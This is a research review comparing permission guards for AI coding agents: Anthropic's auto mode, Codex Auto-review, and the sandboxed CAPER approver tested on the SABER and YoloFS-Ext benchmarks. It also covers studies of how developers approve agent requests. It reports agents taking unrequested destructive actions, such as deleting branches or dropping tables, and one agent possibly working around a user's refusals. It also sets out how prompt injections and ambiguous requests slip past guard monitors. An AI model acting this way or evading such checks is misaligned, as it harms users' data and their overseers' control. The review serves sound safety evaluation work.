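| Miss rate | 17% | 81.0% | 70.3% |
| Safe actions | 10,000 calls, nearly all presumed safe | 111 | 69 |
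| False-alarm rate | 0.4% | 19.8% | 31.9% |

The project edits explain only about 11 percentage points of the difference between 17% and 81%. They also depend on an artificial feature of the test, which counts changing a local list of stored files as deleting the files. With ordinary cloud storage, editing such a list would usually delete nothing. Ji and colleagues reply that some real projects keep live state in local files, such as configuration files that a team uses to manage its servers. The file-deletion task accounts for most of the unsafe edits, but the miss rate is high even without it. In the other three tasks, auto mode allowed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%.

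Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Each of Anthropic's 52 actions had seemed wrong to someone during or after ordinary work. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so whether an action is safe often depends on a fact such as who owns a job. The agent could look that up, but the classifier never sees the result. They also define "unsafe" more broadly, to include any action on a target outside the authorised set, however little damage it would do.

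Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's, which seems right. But the ambiguous requests they tested are realistic, since two of the four tasks closely resemble Anthropic's own examples of what auto mode should block. In one example, an agent deletes remote branches after a vague request, and in the other, it guesses which job "my job" refers to. Auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unsafe actions in the branch task and 17 of 32 in the job task.

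Auto mode allowed more of the unsafe actions when the request named a single target (94.4%) than when it covered a wide range of targets (77.6%). Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier responds to the size of an operation instead of checking whether each target belongs to the user, though they say the mix of tasks explains part of the trend. When the stakes were higher, the classifier blocked more actions but was not much better at telling unsafe ones from safe ones. For requests that concerned production systems or other shared resources, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

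With auto mode on, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when nothing checked its actions. The difference is four tasks out of 128, and it could easily be chance because Ji and colleagues ran each request only once. Their study covers one model and the classifier as it was in April 2026.

### More context for the classifier

According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, the classifier now receives the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination is public or private before an upload of code. This information comes from the system, not the agent, so it restores some of the missing context without exposing the classifier to the agent's own justifications. It would help the classifier judge a careless repository reset, but probably not determine who owns a job on a computing cluster.

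Leaks of code or secrets now fall under a rule that users can't waive in auto mode. To send such data out, they have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier no longer has to judge whether the user has consented to these actions, which avoids the weakness that Anthropic could not fix by rewording the prompt.

Some of the changes followed a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that succeeded. After Anthropic hardened the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

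The result on unseen attacks is more informative, because a developer can always patch the specific failures it has been given. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of attacks or a separate miss rate for the unseen set. It also warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

### Codex Auto-review and the Trajectory Labs test

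OpenAI introduced a similar guard for its own coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks the user for permission to do anything beyond it. In Auto-review mode, a second agent answers these requests. In their illustration, based on use inside OpenAI, Codex attempts 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay within the sandbox. The second agent reviews the other 720 and refuses 7. Codex then finds a safer route in 4 of these cases and stops to ask the user in 3.

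Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what a guard should read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the guard in Codex receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does. Anthropic's classifier could not do this in its March design. Reading tool results exposes the Codex guard to anything an attacker has planted in them.

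Codex interrupts the agent after 3 consecutive refusals, or 10 within the last 50 reviews. A user can then override a refusal, but the override allows only one retry of that exact action, and the guard reviews the retry as well.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review missed 9.7% of artificial overeager actions and 0.7% of artificial prompt injections that would run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises the second figure to 9.8%, though the team considers most of the extra misses too minor to matter. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, but those actions were real. That classifier also did much better on artificial cases than on real ones, though the artificial cases covered only data leaks. Trębacz and colleagues say testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they advise against treating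 it as a guarantee.

The only direct comparison comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against both products, in the versions available on July 17th 2026. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| | No approval check | With the product's guard |
|---|---|---|
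| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The first column shows that Anthropic's models resisted almost every attack with no guard, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The zero that Anthropic presents as a result for auto mode is therefore mostly due to the models. Auto-review had far more attacks to stop and cut the success rate by about 69%. The test is good evidence that the Claude models were harder to redirect than GPT-5.6 Sol in these scenarios, but it provides very little evidence about which company has the better guard.

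Finding no successful attacks in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% in similar ones. Running each scenario ten times does not provide ten independent tests. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which left out any protections in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change them. Later in August, Willison (2026) relayed in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* a security researcher's claim to have found an attack that usually succeeds against Opus 5 in auto mode.

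### From research preview to default

Auto mode was first offered to customers on one business plan. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, called it a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. The announcement also named ambiguous intent and missing knowledge of the user's systems as likely causes of misses, the two conditions Ji and colleagues later tested.

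On August 14th 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. Version 2.1.283 later extended the default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On October 22nd Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later on Pro, Max and Team.

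Anthropic defends the change by arguing that auto mode only has to do better than a typical user. Its main evidence is an experiment in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a language model graded the harm. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

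For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves. Its August data cover only Claude Code, where most users are developers and version control can undo many mistakes. Version control can't undo an email sent from one of the other apps.

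## Judging a command by what it does: the CAPER experiments

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and compile the project again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What `clean` does depends on the project's Makefile, which contains its build instructions. In one workspace it deletes only a `build` folder, which the next command recreates, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. An approver that reads only the request and the command can't tell these cases apart because the text is identical.

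Wu and colleagues use this example to explain CAPER (Consequence-Aware Permission), which runs the command in a container and checks what changed before deciding whether to keep the result. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode doesn't receive the results of file reads, so it has no access to the Makefile's contents unless the agent wrote them during the session.

This problem also turns up in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed incidents, demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses. In 52 of them, a filter failed because it checked the wording of a command instead of its effect. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information, for example by showing only `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code the script contains. Public reports can't show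 how often such failures happen, because people don't report the commands that work.

### From snapshot to verdict

With CAPER, the agent works in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access. When the agent proposes a shell command, CAPER saves a snapshot of the container and runs the command inside it. A tracing tool records the files the command opens, the processes it starts and the connections it attempts. CAPER holds back the command's output until the approver has decided.

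The raw trace is mostly routine activity, such as loading software libraries, and has a median length of 62.5 KB in the SABER tests described below. CAPER reduces it to an effects report with a median length of 0.9 KB. The report lists the files the command created, changed or deleted, its connection attempts, its output, and any reads of passwords or other protected data. For small text files, it includes the old and new wording. If a process printed something or tried to send it, the report also lists the files the process had already read, so the approver can see where the data may have come from.

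The approver is a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It reads the user's task, the session so far, the command and the effects report, then answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason. Its instructions include a warning not to obey anything written in this material. The warning is necessary because CAPER's approver, unlike auto mode's classifier, reads tool results, which can contain planted instructions.

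If the approver allows the command, CAPER deletes the snapshot, keeps the container as the command left it and releases the output, so the command runs only once. If the approver blocks it, CAPER discards the container, starts a new one from the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

In one test, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. CAPER's effects report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because it would lose data with no backup. The agent then read the migration script, copied the database and ran only the script, which left the tables intact.

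The shrinking file was a useful but crude clue. Deleting `customers_old` would also shrink a database, whether the table was obsolete or the billing system read it every night. An approver who observes a command's effects can see what it did in the container, but not whether the user wanted it or who else depends on the data.

### Harm on SABER

In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 716 tasks in small software projects. The user's request always looks reasonable. The danger comes from instructions planted in the project, from a risky shortcut the agent chooses itself, or from the agent missing a warning, such as a note that the database is in production use. Fixed rules check the agent's commands and their results for harm. A language model then looks for harm the rules missed, but can't overturn a violation they found.

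Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that require only shell commands. They ran the agent, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, with no approver, with CAPER and with six other systems. Four of the six (auto mode, TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard) judge the text of requests, commands or sessions.

Another is CARE, a rule-based checker for shell commands. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*CARE*, 2026) designed it to score a command on its structure, the program it calls, the files it touches and its resemblance to known dangerous patterns, and to send only unclear cases to a language model. In their own tests, CARE took an average of 2.3 milliseconds per command and stopped 0.91% of safe ones.

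The last is YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files. After each command, the agent sees what changed and can undo it. The user reviews the remaining changes at the end.

| System | Tasks ending in harm | Tasks completed safely | Commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 19.7% | 57.4% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 11.6% |
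| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 22.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 53.1% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 52.1% | 10.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 10.1% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 24.8% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 23.7% |

CAPER's harm rate was less than half that of any of the other six systems. TS-Guard blocked nearly as many commands as CAPER but prevented almost no harm, so blocking more commands can't fully explain CAPER's lower harm rate. CARE, which is never given the user's request, did about as well as auto mode.

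Code tampering and information leaks were much rarer with CAPER than with auto mode, but data destruction was about as common. The published percentages imply that code tampering occurred in 3 of 114 tasks with CAPER and 20 with auto mode, information leaks in 4 of 92 tasks with CAPER and 17 with auto mode, and data destruction in 11 of 77 tasks with CAPER and 10 with auto mode. This is probably because data destruction is often obvious from the text of a command, such as `DROP TABLE customers_old`, so an approver gains less from watching the command run.

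CAPER kept the harm rate low, but it also blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks, and the agent completed fewer tasks safely than it did with no approver. Wu and colleagues point out that the share of safe outcomes was about the same with CAPER (67.8%) as without an approver (66.6%), but that measure also counts tasks that the agent declined or paused to ask about. SABER has no harmless versions of its tasks, so its results can't show how many of CAPER's blocks were false alarms.

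The harm rates depend on how each team counts. Hu and colleagues report harm in 54.7% of runs for Claude Opus 4.6, the safest of the 13 models they tested, but they exclude from the total harmless runs in which the agent failed or refused needlessly. Both teams tested DeepSeek-V3.2 without an approver. Its harm rate was about 69% of all runs, calculated from Hu and colleagues' figures, and 52.7% in Wu and colleagues' tests.

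### The harmless twins

To measure false alarms, Wu and colleagues built YoloFS-Ext from 13 small projects that Zhong and colleagues had used to test YoloFS. The user asks the agent to run a tool, for example to format the code. The tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the request didn't mention. The tool can be a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program without its source code. These variations give 102 dangerous tasks.

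Each dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request and command. Only the tool's code differs, and the twin's version does its job and nothing else. An approver that blocks the twin's tool has therefore raised a false alarm. A guard that blocked every unfamiliar tool would get a perfect score for preventing harm, but it would have a false-alarm rate of 100% on the twins.

| System | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Dangerous tool blocked | Harmless twin blocked |
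|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | 17.6% | – | – |
| CARE | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 62.7% | 18.6% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | 22.5% | – | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 40.2% | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 7.8% | 60.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

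The five guards that read text blocked dangerous tools and their harmless twins at nearly the same rates, so their blocks depended little on whether a tool was dangerous. CAPER blocked 86 of the 102 dangerous tools and one harmless twin. In 31% of the dangerous tasks, the agent with CAPER did no harm but failed to finish the job.

More tasks ended in harm with TS-Guard than with no approver. It blocked 38.9% of all commands but rarely the one that ran the dangerous tool. Without a guard, an agent sometimes reads a tool's code first and decides not to run it. TS-Guard may have blocked some of those harmless checks and then let the tool run.

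CAPER's 1.0% counts only blocks of the tool itself. CAPER blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks, and only 102 of the 204 are dangerous, so it must have blocked a command in at least five of the twins.

The benchmark is also easier than real work because the harm always falls on a file outside the request. YoloFS-Ext never tests judgments about consent, such as whether "Clean up the PR" permits a force-push, the kind of question that auto mode's classifier often gets wrong. In fact, the approver did best when Wu and colleagues showed it only the command and its effects, without the user's request. Harm fell to 1.0%, and the approver blocked no twins.

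### Predicted and observed effects

A model could instead predict what a command will do, which would take fewer resources. Wu and colleagues tested this approach by giving GPT-5.6 Luna the command and up to 16 files that the command referred to, directly or through other files. They then replaced the effects report with Luna's prediction. The approver was the same model throughout.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
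|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Session and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Session, command and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Session, command and observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented harm in only four more tasks than observation did. But the approver still blocked most of the harmless twins. It blocked all of those with a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read, and 46% of those with a plain script, which the model could read. Wu and colleagues attribute this blocking to the uncertainty that remains after a prediction.

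The table also shows that most of CAPER's reduction in harm comes from its strict approver. Even with no effects report, this approver cut harm from 71.6% to 17.6% by blocking many commands. Observing the effects reduced harm by another 10 percentage points and false alarms by 61, so its main benefit is letting a strict approver allow harmless commands.

A weaker model benefited less as the approver. With observed effects, it blocked 4.9% of the twins instead of 53.9%, but its harm rate rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. It may have treated an effects report with no obvious damage as evidence that the command was safe. The contents of changed files matter too. When Wu and colleagues removed them from the effects report, the harm rate nearly doubled to 13.7%, because the report then showed only that an overwritten file's size had changed.

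Other teams have built guards that rely on prediction. *SafePred* (2026) reports that its guard raised compliance with policy from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, a benchmark of short-term risks. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently tested predictive guards on a benchmark of digital office tasks. Letting predictions block actions raised the safety scores of all four models by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but it used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and lowered task completion for three of the models. When the agent received predictions only as advice, two of the four models became less safe.

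Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the predictions and found that some of the safety gain remained. This fits the results from the twins, since an inaccurate warning can still make a model more cautious.

### How fair the comparison is

Wu and colleagues ran each system once on each task. Qwen3Guard's harm rate on YoloFS-Ext gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. The guard blocked nothing, so its harm rate should have matched that of the agent with no approver, but it was 4 percentage points lower. CAPER's lead on that benchmark is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between the other guards mean little.

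The team built YoloFS-Ext itself and changed SABER's rules for judging harm after finding that the original rules counted some harmless commands as harmful. This lowered every system's harm rate, and CAPER's fell by the largest proportion. CAPER would still have come first under the original rules, with a harm rate of 9.0% compared with 16.0% for auto mode.

The SABER rates cover only tasks that received a final verdict with every system. The published percentages for each type of harm imply that 580 of the 682 tasks were counted. The missing tasks are unevenly spread, and only 47 of the 84 tasks on destroying file systems remain. Hu and colleagues mention that destructive actions sometimes leave the sandbox unable to continue, which could explain the gap. If so, the comparison leaves out some of the worst outcomes, and it isn't clear which systems would gain from including them.

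Wu and colleagues tested auto mode in the official Claude Code software but used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, whereas Anthropic's March version used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using the same model in both systems makes the comparison of the two methods better. But Anthropic developed its classifier prompt for its own model, so auto mode might do better with that model than it did in these tests.

The best evidence against judging commands by their text alone comes from running CAPER inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier. This comparison keeps the agent, the approver's model and the surrounding software the same. On SABER, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with the built-in classifier, compared with 10.0% with CAPER. On YoloFS-Ext, the harm rate was 62.7% with the classifier and only 6.9% with CAPER. CAPER's 6.7% on SABER comes from different agent software, so part of that lead over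 auto mode is not due to the approval method.

Even this comparison changes more than the evidence, because CAPER's approver also has its own prompt and reads tool results. Wu and colleagues ran the approver without effects reports on SABER but give only its cost and speed, not its harm rate, so we don't know how much of the improvement on SABER came from observing effects.

The test was least fair to YoloFS, which relies on a person to approve access to sensitive files and to review changes before they become permanent. Wu and colleagues left out both steps and judged the files as the agent would have handed them over. The 35.3% is therefore the share of tasks in which damage remained for the user to review, and a careful user could still have rejected it. In Zhong and colleagues' own test of 11 tasks, Claude undid the damage in 8 and left the other 3 for the user. That test didn't involve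 a real user either, because a program answered the permission requests.

The results support Wu and colleagues' argument that the agent shouldn't judge its own commands. The agent in their test undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. In Zhong and colleagues' test, Claude noticed that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but thought this was a normal part of deployment.

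### The cost of running first, and what rollback can't undo

CAPER's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about the same as without an effects report. The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. With about ten decisions per task, approval takes roughly 40 seconds per task. A SABER task cost 1.9 cents on average, compared with 0.6 cents with no approver, and nearly all of the increase paid for the approver's model. These projects were small, and scanning a large one for changes before and after every command would probably take longer.

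Rollback restores files but not running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a faster way to save and restore sandboxes, warns that undoing only the file changes leaves the files and the running programs inconsistent with each other. If the agent had started a test server before a blocked command, the server would presumably not be running in the new container.

CAPER checks only shell commands. The surrounding software handles direct file edits, so an edit that overwrites a settings file can do harm without a test run. CAPER also judges commands one at a time, and Zhao and colleagues found that agents broke safety rules later in a task even when a sandbox had verified the predictions for individual actions. A program may also behave differently the next time it runs. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about CAPER and adapts to it.

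CAPER's most serious limit is that it can't show what a command would do outside the container. If `customers_old` is in a database file in the workspace, CAPER can delete the table, inspect the result and restore it. If the table is on a company server, the container can't reach it, and the effects report shows only a failed connection. Wu and colleagues suggest sending such traffic to a stand-in that records each request and returns a placeholder. The approver would then see the request, but not what it would do to the real server.

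*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds outgoing actions until they pass a check. Once an action is released, the system can only record it or try to make up for any damage. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) proposes that a sandbox should have a way to reverse each outside action it permits, for example by shutting down a cloud server that the agent started. An email can't be reversed this way because it stays in the recipient's inbox.

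## Whether developers examine what they approve

CAPER's approver is a language model, so it processes the whole effects report every time, but a developer may approve the same report without reading it. How often this happens matters for any human approval gate. It also matters for the argument for auto mode, because Anthropic compares its classifier with typical users, who may not read carefully.

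### One dangerous command per tester

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 testers it had hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the command did no damage.

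The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
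| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode missed 11.0%. If either one could stop a command, 110 dangerous commands would still have run, only slightly fewer than the 116 under auto mode alone. Testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. A reviewer who received only a few doubtful requests might examine them more closely than these testers did, but the experiment didn't test this.

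Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

Approval fatigue probably explains some of this difference, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two rates describe different people. Someone who had reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the misses, because most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts before it. If every tester had done as well as the early group, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143.

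### How much the experiment supports

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, give the number of distinct commands or identify who chose them. The choice of commands could have greatly affected the results, because Anthropic also writes the classifier's block rules, and the classifier would easily recognise commands taken from the same categories as those rules.

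Clearly dangerous commands are also the ones a classifier should judge best, because whether to block them hardly depends on what the user wants. When Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on ambiguous maintenance requests, it allowed 81% of the unsafe actions. They had no human reviewers for comparison, so it is unknown whether people would have done better.

The testers worked in a disposable environment rather than on their own code, so they had less reason to read a prompt than a developer who could lose a week's work. Some may have noticed the destructive command and approved it because it could do no harm. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, and it is hard to say which effect was stronger. Developers working on their own projects may well catch more than 13.6%, though they would need to catch over six times as many to match auto mode.

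The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate for either side, because it counted only decisions on dangerous commands. Auto mode had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% in Anthropic's March test, so it doesn't simply block everything, but that test used an earlier version and different data. In its announcement, Anthropic adds that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, have included a block since mid-May, but it doesn't report how many of those blocks were justified.

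Even so, the difference between the testers and auto mode is too large to dismiss. Auto mode is much more likely than a person with little at stake to stop one plainly dangerous command among routine ones.

### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; in March it put the figure at 93%. It acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

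Approval rates alone can't show whether developers examine what they approve. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. The first refuses all 10, plus 20 safe ones because she wants the agent to take a different approach. The second refuses 30 safe requests for the same reason and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests. A perfect reviewer who refused only the dangerous requests would approve 99%, which is higher than the rate that Anthropic finds worrying.

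The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, but newer models may also have proposed fewer unwanted actions. Some users had switched to auto mode by August, which could have changed the mix of users who still receive prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Anthropic treats this as evidence that users examine plans more carefully. That is plausible, though rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a better one. The 39% figure at least shows that users will refuse the agent when they have an opinion about what it proposes.

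Many users have also arranged to receive fewer requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a nearly as broad rule, such as one allowing every Python command. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users with very broad rules could be about 48% or about 24%.

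Among all users, 62% had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that turns off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. These figures are better evidence for auto mode than the approval rate is, because they show that many people would otherwise have no check at all. Their choices may be reasonable, for example if the agent runs in a sandbox with nothing valuable inside.

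### Harm in flagged sessions

The real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged all came from accounts that let the company use their data for training and analysis. A language model rated each session's harm from 0 to 10. A score of 0 meant a reversible action in the local workspace, 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The model also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

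The rate of serious unrequested harm, defined as a severity of 7 or more, was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode. Anthropic says manual approval also did worse at every other severity level it tested.

These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, including 6 with serious unrequested harm, and the systems flag all 6. If they flag 95 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contain serious harm. If they flag 250 auto mode sessions in total, the figure is 2.4%. The two modes would be equally safe, and the percentages would differ only because the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode.

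Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions ran in each mode or how many it flagged, so readers can't check for this. The true difference could also be larger than the published one if, for example, the systems flag more harmless sessions under manual approval, which would lower that mode's percentage. The number of harmful actions per thousand sessions of similar work would be a more useful figure.

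### Careful code review, less careful approval

Anthropic's records show what users clicked, but not how closely they looked. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) studied that in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. In August and September 2026, they recruited people through social media and Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. They received 583 submissions and discarded nearly two-thirds, mostly because people had finished too quickly. Nearly 80% of the remaining developers used Claude Code.

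The survey asked how often developers approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 203 developers, 130 (64%) often did so for at least one type. This was nearly as common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote (64 of 105, or 61%) as among the others (65 of 97, or 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

A code reviewer sees a finished change and can return to it later, but someone approving a command has to predict its effects, often while doing something else. Those effects may never appear in the code. Deleting `customers_old`, for example, could leave the code unchanged, so a developer who read every changed line would find nothing unusual.

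The 61% includes any developer who approved at least one of the seven types this way, so it may sound worse than it is. For individual types, the share of all developers who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Wu, Wermke and colleagues also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, and they don't count it as a mistake. They didn't ask about allow rules, which affect the kinds of requests that developers still see.

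Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after the team accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who give their agents more freedom may both see more go wrong and spend less time on each request, so the association doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

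Developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new versions of a file side by side, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review. These types included destructive commands and changes to production settings. The diff may give developers something concrete to check, or those who inspect diffs may be more careful in general.

### How practitioners handle requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked more directly how people handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of them based in Sweden, between June and August 2026. The interviews usually lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered what participants thought their agents were doing, how they responded to requests and what they would refuse. The researchers grouped the answers into themes, many of which they used in a survey. Of the 115 survey respondents,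 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Some said they looked only at certain details, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher.

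About 77% of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% looked more closely at unexpected requests. Nearly all were more willing to allow actions that only read data. But 61.7% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrative control of the computer. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion entirely, and one interviewee preferred to do any justified deletion personally.

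If people follow these rules, an approval rate of 97% would be less alarming, because they would be saving their attention for the requests that need it. The tester experiment suggests that they often don't, since its commands were the kind that most respondents say they check closely. However, the testers and the survey respondents were different people in different situations, and neither survey observed any approvals. Self-reports can also depend on the question. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.

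The interviews help explain why people stop reading. One participant objected that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver work. A third worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

Refusing a request could be confusing too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also recommend that requests show whether an action can be undone, and how.

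Both phases relied on unpaid volunteers from the researchers' networks and online communities, who may have stronger opinions about permissions than most users. The survey didn't record which agent people used, so it can't show whether some products lead people to read more carefully than others do.

### The case for redesigning human approval

Wang and colleagues argue that developers should redesign human confirmation rather than let a model decide for people who approve without looking. They think models can't yet verify what a user intends.

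Wang and colleagues begin their argument with the user's instructions. A guard has to compare an action with a request such as "fix this bug", which doesn't settle whether the agent may change the database or restart a server. If the request is vague, the comparison is unreliable however capable the guard is. They cite a study of programming tasks in which agents that could ask clarifying questions did up to 74% better than agents that couldn't. They also cite evidence that models trained as judges become much less accurate on cases unlike their training data.

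They contrast this guesswork with direct instructions. If a user allows an agent to read files only inside one project folder, ordinary software can enforce that rule exactly, whereas a guard model has to guess whether reading a system file is relevant to a bug.

This is convincing for a rule that someone has thought about, but much less so for a click on "approve". In Anthropic's experiment, 910 people approved a clearly dangerous command, and probably few of them would have wanted it to run on their own computers. An approval shows what the user wants only if the user understood the request. Salerno and colleagues also warn that, in systems that learn from past decisions, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure.

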